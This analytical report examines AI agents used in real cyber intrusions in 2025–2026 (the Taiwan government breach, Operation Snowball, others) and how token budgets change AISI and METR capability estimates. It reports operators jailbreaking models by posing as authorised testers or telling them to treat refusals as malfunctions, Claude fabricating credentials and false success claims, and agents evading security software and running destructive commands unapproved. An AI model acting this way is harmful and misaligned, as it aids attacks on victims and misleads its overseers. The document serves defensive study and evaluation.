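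Clock time alone can't explain the figure. In both timed examples, Claude accounts for 95–97% of the combined time if short runs are paired with short reviews. The operators may have worked longer on other parts of the campaign, or Anthropic may have counted tasks instead of minutes. None of the versions clearly includes the work of building the framework. If that took a team several weeks, the human share of the whole effort would be much higher, although the group could spread that work over later campaigns.

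Anthropic bases the estimate on the pace of the work, the number of requests and patterns of activity. At its peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second, which rules out a person typing each one. The web summary first gave the rate as thousands of requests per second, and Anthropic corrected it the next day. Technology Magazine (2026) still printed the wrong rate in January. The correct rate is better evidence of automation than of judgement, because ordinary scanning software also works far faster than people.

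In remarks quoted by CyberScoop, Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks. But she pointed out that outsiders didn't know which tasks AI had really sped up and which the attackers could have done with standard tools. They also didn't know how often people had to step in or how reliable the results were. She wanted to see prompts, code samples and failures.

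Other critics objected that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as the addresses of attacking computers, that let other organisations check whether the same group has attacked them. Toby Murray, a computer security researcher at the University of Melbourne, noted that a recent warning about Chinese espionage from US and allied agencies did include detailed indicators. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, also doubted that the hackers had got Claude to work as reliably as Anthropic's account implies, and suggested that Claude's false claims of success might explain why so few attacks worked. In CyberScoop's article, the British researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and existing defences could detect them.

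Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others that have information-sharing agreements with it. Graham confirmed under oath that the company had taken steps to share them with partners, including other AI developers. This partly answers the complaint that defenders got nothing useful, though most organisations have no such agreement. An attacker's address can help prove that an intrusion took place, but it can't settle the argument over autonomy, because only the record of prompts and replies would show whether Claude or an operator made a given decision.

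Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of scaring people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence, according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. Anthropic has political interests in the case, and Graham used his testimony to argue for limits on selling advanced chips to China. Those interests are a reason to want outside checks on the company's figures, but they are not evidence that the figures are wrong. Anthropic's report also discloses facts that make the attack look less impressive, such as the invented credentials and the many failed intrusions.

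The two sides disagree less about the role of people than the headlines suggest. Klein told the Wall Street Journal, in a remark that Technology Magazine reprints, that a person was involved at only "a few critical chokepoints". He also told CyberScoop that the work would have taken a team of about ten without AI, but that the attack still needed a human operator and was "not fully automatic or fully agentic". The full title of the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) similarly describes the operation as "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous".

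## What do the agent-run intrusions of 2026 add?

In 2025, the company that supplied the model uncovered the espionage campaign, but it could see little beyond how its own product was used. In 2026, security researchers repeatedly found the intruders' working folders, which contained the agents' transcripts and reports. These files show more clearly what one session left for the next. They also suggest some operators now give their agents much less direction than the 2025 group did.

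Two cases left enough records to follow in detail. One was a four-day operation against government systems in Asia, and the other was an attack on a European telecoms provider that lasted more than two weeks.

### Four days in July

The Israeli security company Dream published its research on the government breach on 12 August. According to CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan*, Dream had found a 160-megabyte online archive of nearly 1,400 files that the intruders' software had produced over about four days in early July. Dream did not name the government, but the Financial Times identified it as Taiwan's.

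The software combined two free agent programs, Hermes and OpenClaw, and worked in 12 waves. In each wave it started up to eight sub-agents, each with its own target or technique. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026) reports that the sub-agents mapped 21 connected government systems, guessed the passwords of 85 employee accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* (Lagonsin, 2026) adds that they set up lasting access to a government web application.

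The waves built on one another. The software kept a ranking of 14 attack chains, each a series of steps towards something valuable, and updated it as evidence came in. SecureWorld describes a score with two layers. One rated the agents' confidence in each finding. The other combined the share of a chain's steps that the agents had already confirmed with the risk that something would block the chain for good. If the agents have confirmed c of a chain's n steps, and b is the estimated probability of such an obstacle, the natural reading is

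score = (c / n) × (1 − b).

A chain with three of its four steps confirmed and a 20% risk of an obstacle would score 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. The fraction of steps confirmed, c/n, grows from wave to wave only if each wave has the results of earlier waves. After a reset, c would be 0 for every chain, so all chains would score 0 and the ranking would no longer help the agents choose where to start.

The best chain used the 85 stolen accounts to reach internal systems. The software gave it a 99% chance of success, and 84 of the 85 accounts, or 98.8%, then worked. This result is weaker evidence for the estimate than SecureWorld takes it to be, because all the accounts went through the same login system. That system asked for no proof of identity beyond a password, and this one weakness decided nearly all the outcomes. The chain is more useful as an example of carry-over, because the agents obtained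 the passwords at one stage and used them at another.

Between attacks, some agents searched published security work for methods that suited the target's systems, a step labelled "Learning Cycles" in the logs. The software used the results in the next wave. When one approach failed, it sent another agent to look for a new one, according to Paganini's (2026) *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan*, which draws on the Financial Times account.

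The number of sessions is uncertain. *Farming The Mainframe* (Exploring ChatGPT, 2026) reports that the sub-agents were lettered A to Q, so there were probably at least 17 sessions. If each agent ran once per wave, the 12 waves of up to eight agents included at most 96 sessions. The newsletter also notes that outsiders don't know which model powered the operation. They therefore can't compare the campaign with that model's benchmark scores.

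Records that carry over are useful only if they are mostly right. In the 2025 campaign, a person had to catch the credentials that Claude invented. Here, separate agents rechecked findings, and the software discarded seven false ones. In one case, the agents suspected a database flaw but later found that an email server had been slow to respond. According to the logs, a finding went through six rounds of verification before it counted as confirmed. But the seven rejections don't show how many false findings got through. If all the agents ran on the same model, the six rounds were also not fully independent, because the model may repeat the same mistake.

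### How much did people do in the government breach?

SecureWorld's headline calls the attack "fully autonomous", but Dream called it "near-autonomous". *Five AI attacks. The same three blind spots* (Cardiet, 2026) points out that most coverage dropped that qualifier. The operators got past the models' refusals by presenting the work as authorised security testing. Dream also wrote that a system like this needs careful tuning of how the agents coordinate and make decisions, and someone had to do that tuning.

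Cris Thomas, a researcher at the software security company Semgrep, similarly told Reuters that somebody had to choose the target and set the objective (Blanchard and Satter, 2026, *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign*). Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs went further and described a hybrid attack combining manual operations with AI agents.

Dream had the agents' files, which might contain little trace of work that a person did by hand on another computer, so its evidence may understate the human share of the work. The ministry could examine the affected systems, but it is hard to tell from those whether an agent or a person was behind each step. The ministry didn't say in its statement how large the human share was.

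### What did Taiwan confirm?

Taiwan's ministry confirmed that overseas attackers had targeted government agencies in July with the help of AI agents such as OpenClaw. It said the affected agencies had since dealt with the problem. Its warnings began on 20 July, about two weeks after the four days the archive covers. The statement, as Blanchard and Satter report it, gives no number of accounts or records. Dream declined to share its data with Reuters.

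Cardiet notes that the counts come from the intruders' own software, although Dream checked the figure of 84 out of 85 accounts. She also reports that a Dream spokesperson told the news site CSO Online that the research had found no evidence of a confirmed breach of "the entity's systems", without naming the entity. This is hard to reconcile with Dream's written claim, quoted by CyberScoop, of "confirmed, real-world compromises against state infrastructure". The spokesperson may have meant only one of the organisations involved.

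Accounts also differ on how far the campaign spread. Lagonsin writes that it "moved into" a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies, and Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* also says it reached them. But in the passage CyberScoop quotes, Dream says only that the attackers scanned these organisations for weaknesses. Almost any organisation on the internet gets scanned, so the evidence for a breach of the government's systems is much better than for a breach of the nuclear agency.

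### Operation Snowball

Malbear Labs found the telecoms case during a routine search for publicly accessible folders. The folder it found held more than 70 session transcripts and the agent's own reports (Mascellino, 2026, *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom*). Over more than two weeks, the agent had attacked the provider and 13 organisations whose systems ran on its data centre and cloud services. Malbear published its research on 8 November and called the campaign Operation Snowball.

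The operator wrote little. The messages, which Malbear translated from Chinese, included "Go on" and "Stop". The operator also gave the agent a range of addresses to attack, put three internal machines off-limits and followed up on the agent's list of weaknesses. Malbear concluded that the operator had handed the intrusion over to the agent and only checked on it occasionally.

This is much looser supervision than in the 2025 espionage campaign, where a person approved each move to a new stage. When security software blocked one attack, the agent tried something else without being told to, and when the software blocked one of its tools, it wrote a replacement. Still, "Go on" suggests that the agent sometimes stopped and waited, so a person may have started some of the later sessions.

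Snowball left several kinds of state. On the provider's network, the agent gained full control of a machine connected to several internal networks and found a second way in elsewhere. It also collected dozens of sets of credentials. Its own folder contained its reports, a toolkit and the list of weaknesses. The model also had about 78,000 characters of standing instructions, including one to treat any refusal as a malfunction. Malbear found no refusals in the transcripts.

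Mascellino doesn't describe a session opening an earlier session's report. But the operator's messages were too short to bring a new session up to date, and the model itself would have kept no memory of earlier sessions, so most likely the agent read its old files or the software loaded parts of them. At roughly five sessions a day, this would have had to happen dozens of times. An evaluator could test how well the model resumes work this way, because Malbear identified it as DeepSeek Flash.

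### What the transcripts support

In judging Snowball's results, it matters whether the evidence is a transcript, which includes what the target's machines sent back, or a report, which is the agent's summary of its own work. According to Malbear, the transcripts show the agent extracting the credentials, private keys and a healthcare organisation's directory of users and computers. The claims about billing records and about 80 backups of monitoring systems come from the agent's reports. So does the claim that the agent reached a database with millions of patient records.

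Mascellino points out that Malbear's post doesn't say whether the company checked these claims with any victim. The post also leaves unclear how much data the agent took and whether it broke into all 13 organisations. Other coverage gave these doubts less attention. The summary in *Jailbroken DeepSeek Agent Evades Antivirus in Telecom Attack* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) lists access to the patient database alongside the breach, qualifying both with a single "reportedly".

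The agent's success rate was also modest. Mascellino names three flaws it exploited, two of which had been public for years. Malbear lists more than a dozen others that the agent targeted, found or kept in its toolkit, and marks none of them as exploited. The agent had two weeks to work, which left time for this many dead ends.

### Campaigns that took hours

Many intrusions don't take weeks. Google's threat researchers described a criminal group whose agents compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours (The Hacker News, *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours*, 2026). John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, expects criminals to prefer attacks that are "faster than we can respond to".

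The Israeli security company Sygnia investigated an extortion case in which a lone attacker compromised a company's Amazon cloud environment in 72 hours. Sygnia thought this would have taken weeks without AI. *Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target* (Muncaster, 2026) describes four tasks the attacker used AI to carry out at the same time: searching for credentials, creating backdoors, copying databases and disrupting services to put pressure on the victim. Gaps in the victim's monitoring and access controls also contributed to the speed of the attack.

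On 2 September, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described an intrusion that took under ten hours. People set the objectives and made the important decisions, while agents did the work in between. News reports compared this with two weeks of human work, but Cardiet notes that Unit 42's own testers estimated that figure. The intruders used the victim's AI service to run the attack, at the victim's expense, so we would learn little about them from a spending limit that is realistic for most attackers.

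The credential theft would barely fit into a six-hour episode, if the test offered as many targets. The cloud extortion would not fit. It also depended on new access keys and accounts that the attacker created in the target's systems, which a reset between episodes would have removed.

Clock time understates the work when many agents run at once. In the government breach, eight agents working nonstop for four days would have worked a total of 768 hours. They surely worked much less, since not every wave used eight agents. But if they worked a tenth of that, about 77 hours, and used tokens at the rate Claude Opus 4.7 did in AgentCyberRange's company networks, they would still have used about 2 billion tokens, 20 times AISI's highest cap. This comparison is rough because the intruders' model may have used tokens at a very different rate.

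In Cardiet's comparison of five cases, the two in which nobody directed the individual steps took the longest. The government breach lasted about four days, and the July incident at the AI company Hugging Face lasted 4.5 days. She concludes that duration depends on how tightly the operator defined the objective. That may be true, but her five cases don't establish it, because the targets were very different and the durations have different end points. The eight minutes for the fastest case cover only the time an intruder took to run code in the victim's cloud account, while the four days for the government breach cover everything in Dream's archive, including the later scans of other organisations.

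### A failed attempt

Unit 42 also reported a case in July that produced no confirmed compromise while the agent worked on its own. *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) describes the attacker as a Chinese speaker who used DeepSeek's models against organisations in Asia. The agent chose its own targets. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* explains that both of the agent's autonomous attempts failed because of how the targets had set up their software. One target's software did not log visitors in automatically, and the other's required them to identify themselves.

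Unit 42 called the margin of failure "narrow" and wrote that targets with weaker default settings would have been susceptible. We can't infer much about the agent's success rate from two attempts, since an agent that gets in half the time would fail both a quarter of the time. But Unit 42's judgement is about targets that the agent did not attack, so it depends on how many organisations leave these settings weak. If one in a hundred does, the agent would need to try about a hundred targets on average to find one, which would be tedious for a person but practical for software that can run for weeks.

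### How common are campaigns that last for days?

In September, Google's researchers wrote that the more advanced attackers were only beginning to move from simple prompting to agents. By 30 October, they had seen enough agent-run intrusions to publish *ARTEX and Friends* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026), which advises defenders on attackers who use ARTEX and similar agent frameworks that developers built for authorised security testing. A month later, *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) described several campaigns that Unit 42 had tracked, in which attackers used autonomous agents with standard hacking tools.

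Such software is also hard to withdraw. ARTEX's developer took it down on 8 October, but the FBI warned in November that modified copies and a paid edition were still in use, according to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026). One copy contained a backdoor, which may have given someone else access to its users' computers. Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that state-affiliated groups have also adopted AI, and have more than doubled their attacks since they began giving it routine tasks.

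All this is good evidence that agents now take part in many intrusions, but a count of attacks doesn't show how long each one lasts. The individual cases are more informative about duration.

The longest case comes from TrendAI, part of the security company Trend Micro, which analysed 200 session logs from a Russian-speaking criminal known as "bandcampro". The logs run from 19 March to 21 April 2026, or about six sessions a day for 34 days. The criminal used an agent to help run a botnet (a network of hijacked computers), and to crack passwords and break into online shops. The agent suggested improvements 59 times without being asked.

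TrendAI found that three text files, totaling about 5 kilobytes, contained everything needed to rebuild the botnet's control system. If the authorities shut that system down, the criminal could give the files to a new session and start again. Crucial state can therefore fit in a few pages of text, which take up hardly any of a model's context window.

In October, the security company VULONE described one operator who ran 66 operations against governments and companies in Asia over 16 days and reached 48 systems (*China-Linked Hackers Targeted Governments Across Asia. We Hacked Their Infrastructure*). This is the company's own account. One person could hardly have carried out about four operations a day by hand.

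Some operators manage many agents at once, and others direct them remotely. Acronis' *BOSSAI* describes a single operator with 12 agents, whose targets in 11 countries included Taiwan's emergency services. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) covers a system with 44 agents. Antoniuk's *Kazakhstan-linked hackers used AI agent to spy on Central Asian governments* (2026) reports that an operator could direct a Hermes agent from a phone through Telegram, and had allowed it to run some potentially destructive commands without approval. An operator with this setup would not have to be at a desk for the work to continue, whereas the 2025 group's activity stopped for evenings and weekends.

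Seven of the 2026 attacks described here have a known duration, excluding the Hugging Face incident, which arose from an OpenAI test rather than an attacker's campaign. Five lasted at least three days, and three of those lasted more than two weeks. Multi-day operation is no longer exceptional among the published cases, but these seven are not a random sample, so we can't use them to estimate the share of all agent-run intrusions that last for days.

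### Why the published cases are unrepresentative

Most of the long cases were discovered because the intruders were careless. Dream found an online archive, Malbear found an open folder, and VULONE found an exposed server. Another exposed server revealed the campaign in Central Asia. The Record's *Hackers used autonomous AI agent to spy on Thailand's finance ministry* reports that researchers at the security company Hunt.io found hundreds of files, including agent logs, while the intrusion was still under way. Groups that secure their own servers are much less likely to appear in this evidence, and they may also be better at breaking in.

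Long campaigns are also easier to find. Suppose that researchers have a 5% chance each day of discovering an intruder's open folder, and that the intruder deletes it when the campaign ends. The chance of finding a campaign that lasts d days is then

1 − 0.95^d,

which is 5% for one day, 19% for four days and 56% for 16 days. The 16-day campaign is 11 times as likely as the one-day campaign to be discovered, even if both kinds are equally common. Some intruders leave their folders online afterwards, which would reduce the difference.

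The same bias affects what we know about carry-over. A campaign whose agents write nothing down leaves no transcripts to find, so inferring from these cases that most agent-run campaigns keep good records would be circular. The cases show only that some campaigns do and that later work can use those records.

Reports from model providers can fill only some of these gaps. The Hacker News reports that Google suspects one China-linked group of running its own model on cloud systems it had broken into. Companies like Anthropic and researchers who find open folders would both miss a group that did this and kept its server closed.

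Commercial interests also affect what gets published. Dream sells security to governments, and its chief strategy officer, Amir Becker, told Lagonsin that "Governments simply aren't ready" for autonomous AI. Sygnia, Malbear's competitors and the other security companies here also gain customers when AI attacks look dangerous. A company that found a folder full of failed attempts would have less reason to publish it, which makes Unit 42's July case unusually valuable. Rivalry can help correct exaggeration, though. Cardiet, whose employer Vectra sells intrusion-detection software, was among those who questioned the more dramatic claims about Dream's case.

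None of this makes it likely that the long campaigns were invented. Several companies found them separately, in different countries and with different victims, and Taiwan's government confirmed an attack. The number of sessions and the duration are the most reliable facts in these accounts, because they come from the files' dates and contents rather than from an agent's judgement of its own success. The claims about what the intruders stole are less reliable.

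| Case | Duration | Sessions | Human role | State kept | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government breach, Dream | About 4 days | 12 waves, perhaps 17–96 sessions | Set up the software and probably chose the target; some manual work, according to Taiwan | Ranked attack chains, findings, 85 accounts, lasting access | Taiwan confirmed an attack but gave no figures |
| Operation Snowball, Malbear | More than 2 weeks | More than 70 | Set targets and limits, checked in briefly | Reports, toolkit, credentials, access to the network | Transcripts support some claims; no reported check with victims |
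| "bandcampro", TrendAI | 34 days covered by logs | 200 logs | One criminal, who used the agent daily | Three short files for rebuilding the control system | Researchers' analysis of the logs |
| Attacks across Asia, VULONE | 16 days | 66 operations | One operator | Files on an exposed server | Researchers' analysis of the server |
| Credential theft, Google | Under 6 hours | Unclear | Unclear | Thousands of stolen credentials | Google's own observations |
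| Cloud extortion, Sygnia | 72 hours | Unclear; four tasks at once | One attacker, with AI assistance | New keys, accounts and backdoors | Sygnia's investigation |
| September intrusion, Unit 42 | Under 10 hours | Unclear | Set objectives and made important decisions | Stolen credentials and cloud keys | Unit 42's investigation |
| July attempts, Unit 42 | Unclear | Two autonomous attempts | The agent chose its own targets | Unclear | Both attempts failed |

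## How much more can agents do when the budget is raised?

The agents behind the government breach may have used billions of tokens, and the one in Operation Snowball worked for more than two weeks. Evaluators who want to observe work on that scale can start by raising their budget caps. Until late 2025, higher caps rarely changed the results, because models lost track of their progress and failed to recover from mistakes. In March 2026, AISI and Irregular reported that this was no longer true of the newest models.

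### Fifty million tokens, a thousand turns

AISI and Irregular each tested models from before November 2025 and models from that month on some of their private cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used compaction or a similar method. Older and newer models both solved more tasks with a larger budget, but the newer models gained more. About 8% of AISI's tasks were first solved between 10 million and 50 million tokens. AISI concludes that recent models can make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as evaluators typically allow.

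Success rates in AISI's tests rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times between those figures, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. Gaining another 25 points would require multiplying the budget by 25 again, to 1.25 billion tokens.

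AISI paid at most just under $60 for 50 million tokens. At that rate, a run of 1.25 billion tokens would cost nearly $1,500, which is little for a criminal who expects a ransom of $75,000 or more. An evaluator who ran 71 tasks five times each at this budget could pay over $500,000. Irregular's costs ranged from an average of under $1 per run on easier tasks to nearly $100 on a few of the hardest.

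AISI and Irregular also calculated the cost per success, which METR, a research non-profit that measures AI capabilities, calls "cost-of-pass". On difficult tasks, this cost first fell and then rose as the budget grew.

A model's cost per success can be lowest at a budget well below the one it needs to reach the limit of its ability. In the Cybench tests by Kassianik and colleagues, the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 76.1% of tasks under a cap of $0.80 and 86.4% under a cap of $2.10. The average cost per solved task rose only from $1.03 to $1.45, but each additional success cost about $4.60. An evaluator looking for value would prefer the lower cap, while an intruder set on one particular company would gladly pay the extra cost.

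With the higher cap, the DeepSeek Flash model made about 145 tool calls per task, while the original Cybench stopped every run after 15 turns. Operation Snowball also ran on a DeepSeek Flash model, possibly another version, so intruders do use models of this kind. GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% of the tasks under the $2.10 cap, most of them for less than $0.80. The benefit of a larger cap therefore depends on how much a model needs to spend to solve a task.

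### Which curves were still rising?

McFadyen and colleagues at AISI then tested whether larger budgets also help outside cybersecurity. They ran six models, three successive releases each from Anthropic and OpenAI dating from May 2025 to March 2026, on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. Every model used the same simple scaffold with compaction, and attempted each task five times with feedback on its answers and five times without. The researchers also reanalysed earlier AISI runs of ten models on CTFs and five models on The Last Ones.

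| Benchmark | Kind of task | Typical published budget (tokens) | Cap in this study | Average gain beyond the typical budget | Models still improving at the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Expert-level mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | Mostly the later ones |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions from many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | A few |
| TerminalBench | Work on a computer's command line | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | All 6 |
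| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | Some |
| HealthBench | Clinical reasoning | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | None |
| AISI's CTFs | Single cyber tasks | No figure | 50 million | No figure | All 10 |
| The Last Ones | 32-step network attack | No figure | 100 million | No figure | 3 of 5 |

Programming agents can benefit from more tokens, despite the small gain on SWE-Bench Pro. Published tests of this benchmark allow up to 250 turns, or about 16 million tokens by the researchers' conversion, so the comparison started from a generous budget. AISI reports that raising a smaller budget, from 1 million to 10 million tokens, improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%.

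The last column of the table uses a lenient definition. McFadyen and colleagues measured how steep each curve was at its end. If y(B) is the success rate in percentage points at the cap B, the slope is

g = (y(B) − y(B/2)) / log₁₀ 2,

and they counted a curve as still rising if g was at least 1. Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, a gain of 0.3 points over the last doubling is enough. Five runs on each of 71 CTF tasks make 355 runs, so two late successes would add almost 0.6 points and pass the test. That all ten models passed is good evidence that some successes still lay beyond the cap, but it doesn't tell us how many.

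A flat curve can mislead too, because a run may stop before it uses up its tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro without feedback, 92% of runs ended because the model kept submitting the same answer, and 8% reached the token cap. A larger budget could not have helped the 92%, but a scaffold that pushed the model towards a different approach might have.

Every model's HealthBench score levelled off within 16,000 tokens, most likely because a model has no way to test clinical advice. AISI thinks extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an attack. Part of the gain on other benchmarks comes from generous scoring, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as a success if any of its submissions was correct. When they counted only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The scoring rule matters less in a CTF, where the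 agent can usually tell when it has found the flag.

Newer models gained more from high budgets mainly because they solved harder tasks and solved them more consistently. To rule out lucky runs, the researchers counted a task as one a model could solve only if at least two separate runs solved it. Each generation could solve more tasks than the last on every benchmark they analysed this way, with some of the largest gains on the CTFs. Newer models also used fewer output tokens, but only on four of the six benchmarks. Evaluations with a low budget cap may therefore underestimate newer models more than older ones.

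### Thirty million tokens to finish a range

The Last Ones is the closest of these tests to a real intrusion. No model that AISI tested could finish it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Every model would have failed under the 2.5-million-token cap that AISI uses for its trend estimates.

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, by AISI and Irregular, gives a broader comparison of seven models from August 2024 to February 2026. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and the researchers saw no plateau. They point out that the operator needs no technical skill to get this gain.

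Later models finished the range more often. AISI reports that GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10, up from 3 of 10 for an earlier checkpoint. A checkpoint is a version of a model saved during training. The newer checkpoint was also the first model to finish AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

With only ten attempts each, two equally good Mythos Preview checkpoints could easily get different results. Given nine successes between them, the newer one would get six or more by chance about 18% of the time. The success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely. The change from 3 to 6 does not measure the effect of a larger budget, because it compares two versions of a model.

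AISI expected scores on The Last Ones to keep rising beyond 100 million tokens, especially for recent models. McFadyen and colleagues found that three of five models were still improving at that cap. Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off, probably because the remaining steps were too hard for it. Mythos Preview also levelled off, at a high average but short of all 32 steps. One extra step in one of its five runs would have counted as growth, so it apparently gained nothing between 50 million and 100 million tokens. The cap is probably not why some of its runs went unfinished.

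### Longer horizons and faster apparent progress

A model's time horizon depends on its success rates, so it also depends on the budget. AISI estimates time horizons for cyber tasks at 80% success. For one recent model, the estimate rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. For the best models, it rose from roughly 2 hours to 14.

The budget also changes how quickly AI seems to be improving. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task. For models from the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million, because the lower cap reduces newer models' measured horizons more than older models'. If a horizon doubled every 4.7 months on the flatter line, it would double every 4.7 / 1.6 ≈ 2.9 months on the steeper one. This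 is only an illustration, because the 4.7-month estimate covers a longer period than the 60% comparison.

The figure of 14 hours is less certain than the direction of the change. When AISI published its estimates with 2.5 million tokens, the longest task in the suite took a human expert 12 hours, and only six tasks took eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the low cap. The 14-hour horizon is therefore probably an extrapolation beyond the tasks in the suite, and the real horizon could be much longer. AISI obtained the figure with a penalised fit, a statistical method that gives a finite answer even when a model solves nearly everything.

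METR also publishes time horizons, which people easily confuse with AISI's. METR's come mostly from software tasks, and its headline figure uses a 50% success rate. A model's 50% horizon is longer than its 80% horizon because a lower required success rate allows for harder tasks. METR also chose its budgets differently, in its original method giving models enough tokens for their success rates to level off.

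*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's latest figures and reports that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. METR (2026) gives a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025.

| | AISI | METR |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 80% | 50% |
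| Tasks | Self-contained cyber tasks | Mostly software |
| Budget | Fixed, at 2.5 million or 50 million tokens | Originally, high enough for success rates to level off |
| Horizon of the best models | About 2 or 14 hours, depending on the budget | Up to 27 hours |
| Doubling time | 4.7 months at 2.5 million tokens, before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 | About 3.6 months |

Both organisations also depend on estimates of how long people take. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis of METR's data, tested how errors in those estimates would affect the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less stable. If METR's testers were systematically faster or slower than typical professionals, by as much as one tester differs from another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. If that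 factor also holds for the newest tasks, a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single horizon, provided that the budget stays the same or keeps up with what the models can use.

### How many tokens does an hour of human work take?

AISI's link between human time and tokens should help evaluators choose a budget for longer tasks. If a task takes a person h hours, the number of tokens an agent needs is roughly

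T = k × h^α,

where k is the number of tokens for a one-hour task and α is the exponent that AISI puts at about 0.7 to 1.0. The round figures in the same AISI note are thousands of tokens for a minute of human work, millions for an hour and billions for a week.

The two statements don't agree. Going from a minute to an hour multiplies the human time by 60 and, taking the round figures literally, the tokens by 1,000, so α = log 1,000 / log 60 ≈ 1.7. From an hour to a 40-hour working week, α is about 1.9, or about 1.35 if "week" means 168 hours. Rounding can't explain the disagreement, because α would be about 1.5 even if a minute's work took 9,000 tokens and a working week's took only 1 billion.

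The scaling assumption matters a great deal for long tasks. If a one-hour task takes 1 million tokens, a 40-hour task would take about 13 million if α is 0.7 and 40 million if α is 1.0, both within AISI's existing caps. The round figures imply at least 1 billion tokens, ten times the highest cap AISI has used.

Observations of long tasks fall between the two. The Last Ones takes a person about 20 hours and an agent at least 30 million tokens. If a one-hour task again takes 1 million tokens, this gives α ≈ 1.1. In MirrorCode, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, agents rebuild existing programs from scratch. One recent model used up to 1 billion tokens on work that would take an engineer weeks. If that work took three working weeks, α would be about 1.4.

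AISI's horizon estimates also suggest a steeper slope. If tokens were a model's only limit, a budget 20 times as large would multiply its horizon by 20^(1/α), which is 20 for α = 1.0 and about 70 for α = 0.7. The horizon of the best models grew from 2 hours to 14, a factor of 7, which corresponds to α ≈ 1.5. This calculation overstates α somewhat because models also fail for reasons other than a lack of tokens.

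Several things could make the fitted exponent too low. AISI can count tokens only for tasks that some agent solved within the cap, so a long task that needs billions of tokens doesn't appear in the data. For each task, AISI also plots the successful run that used the fewest tokens, while a typical run uses more. Errors in the human times also flatten the fitted line, and AISI estimated rather than measured those times for almost two-thirds of its cyber tasks. However, a scaffold without compaction makes the model reread a longer text each turn, so tokens grow faster than the number of turns. This could account for some of the steepness in the round figures.

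AISI said the technical work behind both statements was forthcoming. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, has since examined the same kind of curves, but its abstract gives no exponent for human time. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, evaluators can use the relationship to predict that longer tasks need more tokens, but not to set a token budget for a task that takes a person a week.

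Jorgensen and colleagues offer an explanation for why success rates rise so smoothly with the logarithm of the budget. For any one task, the number of tokens needed for success varies within a fairly narrow range, so the success rate climbs steeply around a certain budget. The smooth line appears only when results are averaged across tasks. If five tasks need about 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 million tokens, each doubling of the budget lets the agent solve one more. The rise would end abruptly if the suite had no harder tasks left.

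### Where more budget buys little

AISI and Irregular cautioned in their March results that METR had seen signs the gains might not continue for all software tasks. Several later results support that caution.

*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou et al., 2026) raised the time limits on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the command-line benchmark, to as much as 32 times the original. More than half of the failed runs had run out of time under the usual limits, but few did under the longest ones, except runs with small models. Agents solved more tasks with more time, but their scores leveled off before they had solved everything, so most of the remaining failures were not caused by lack of time.

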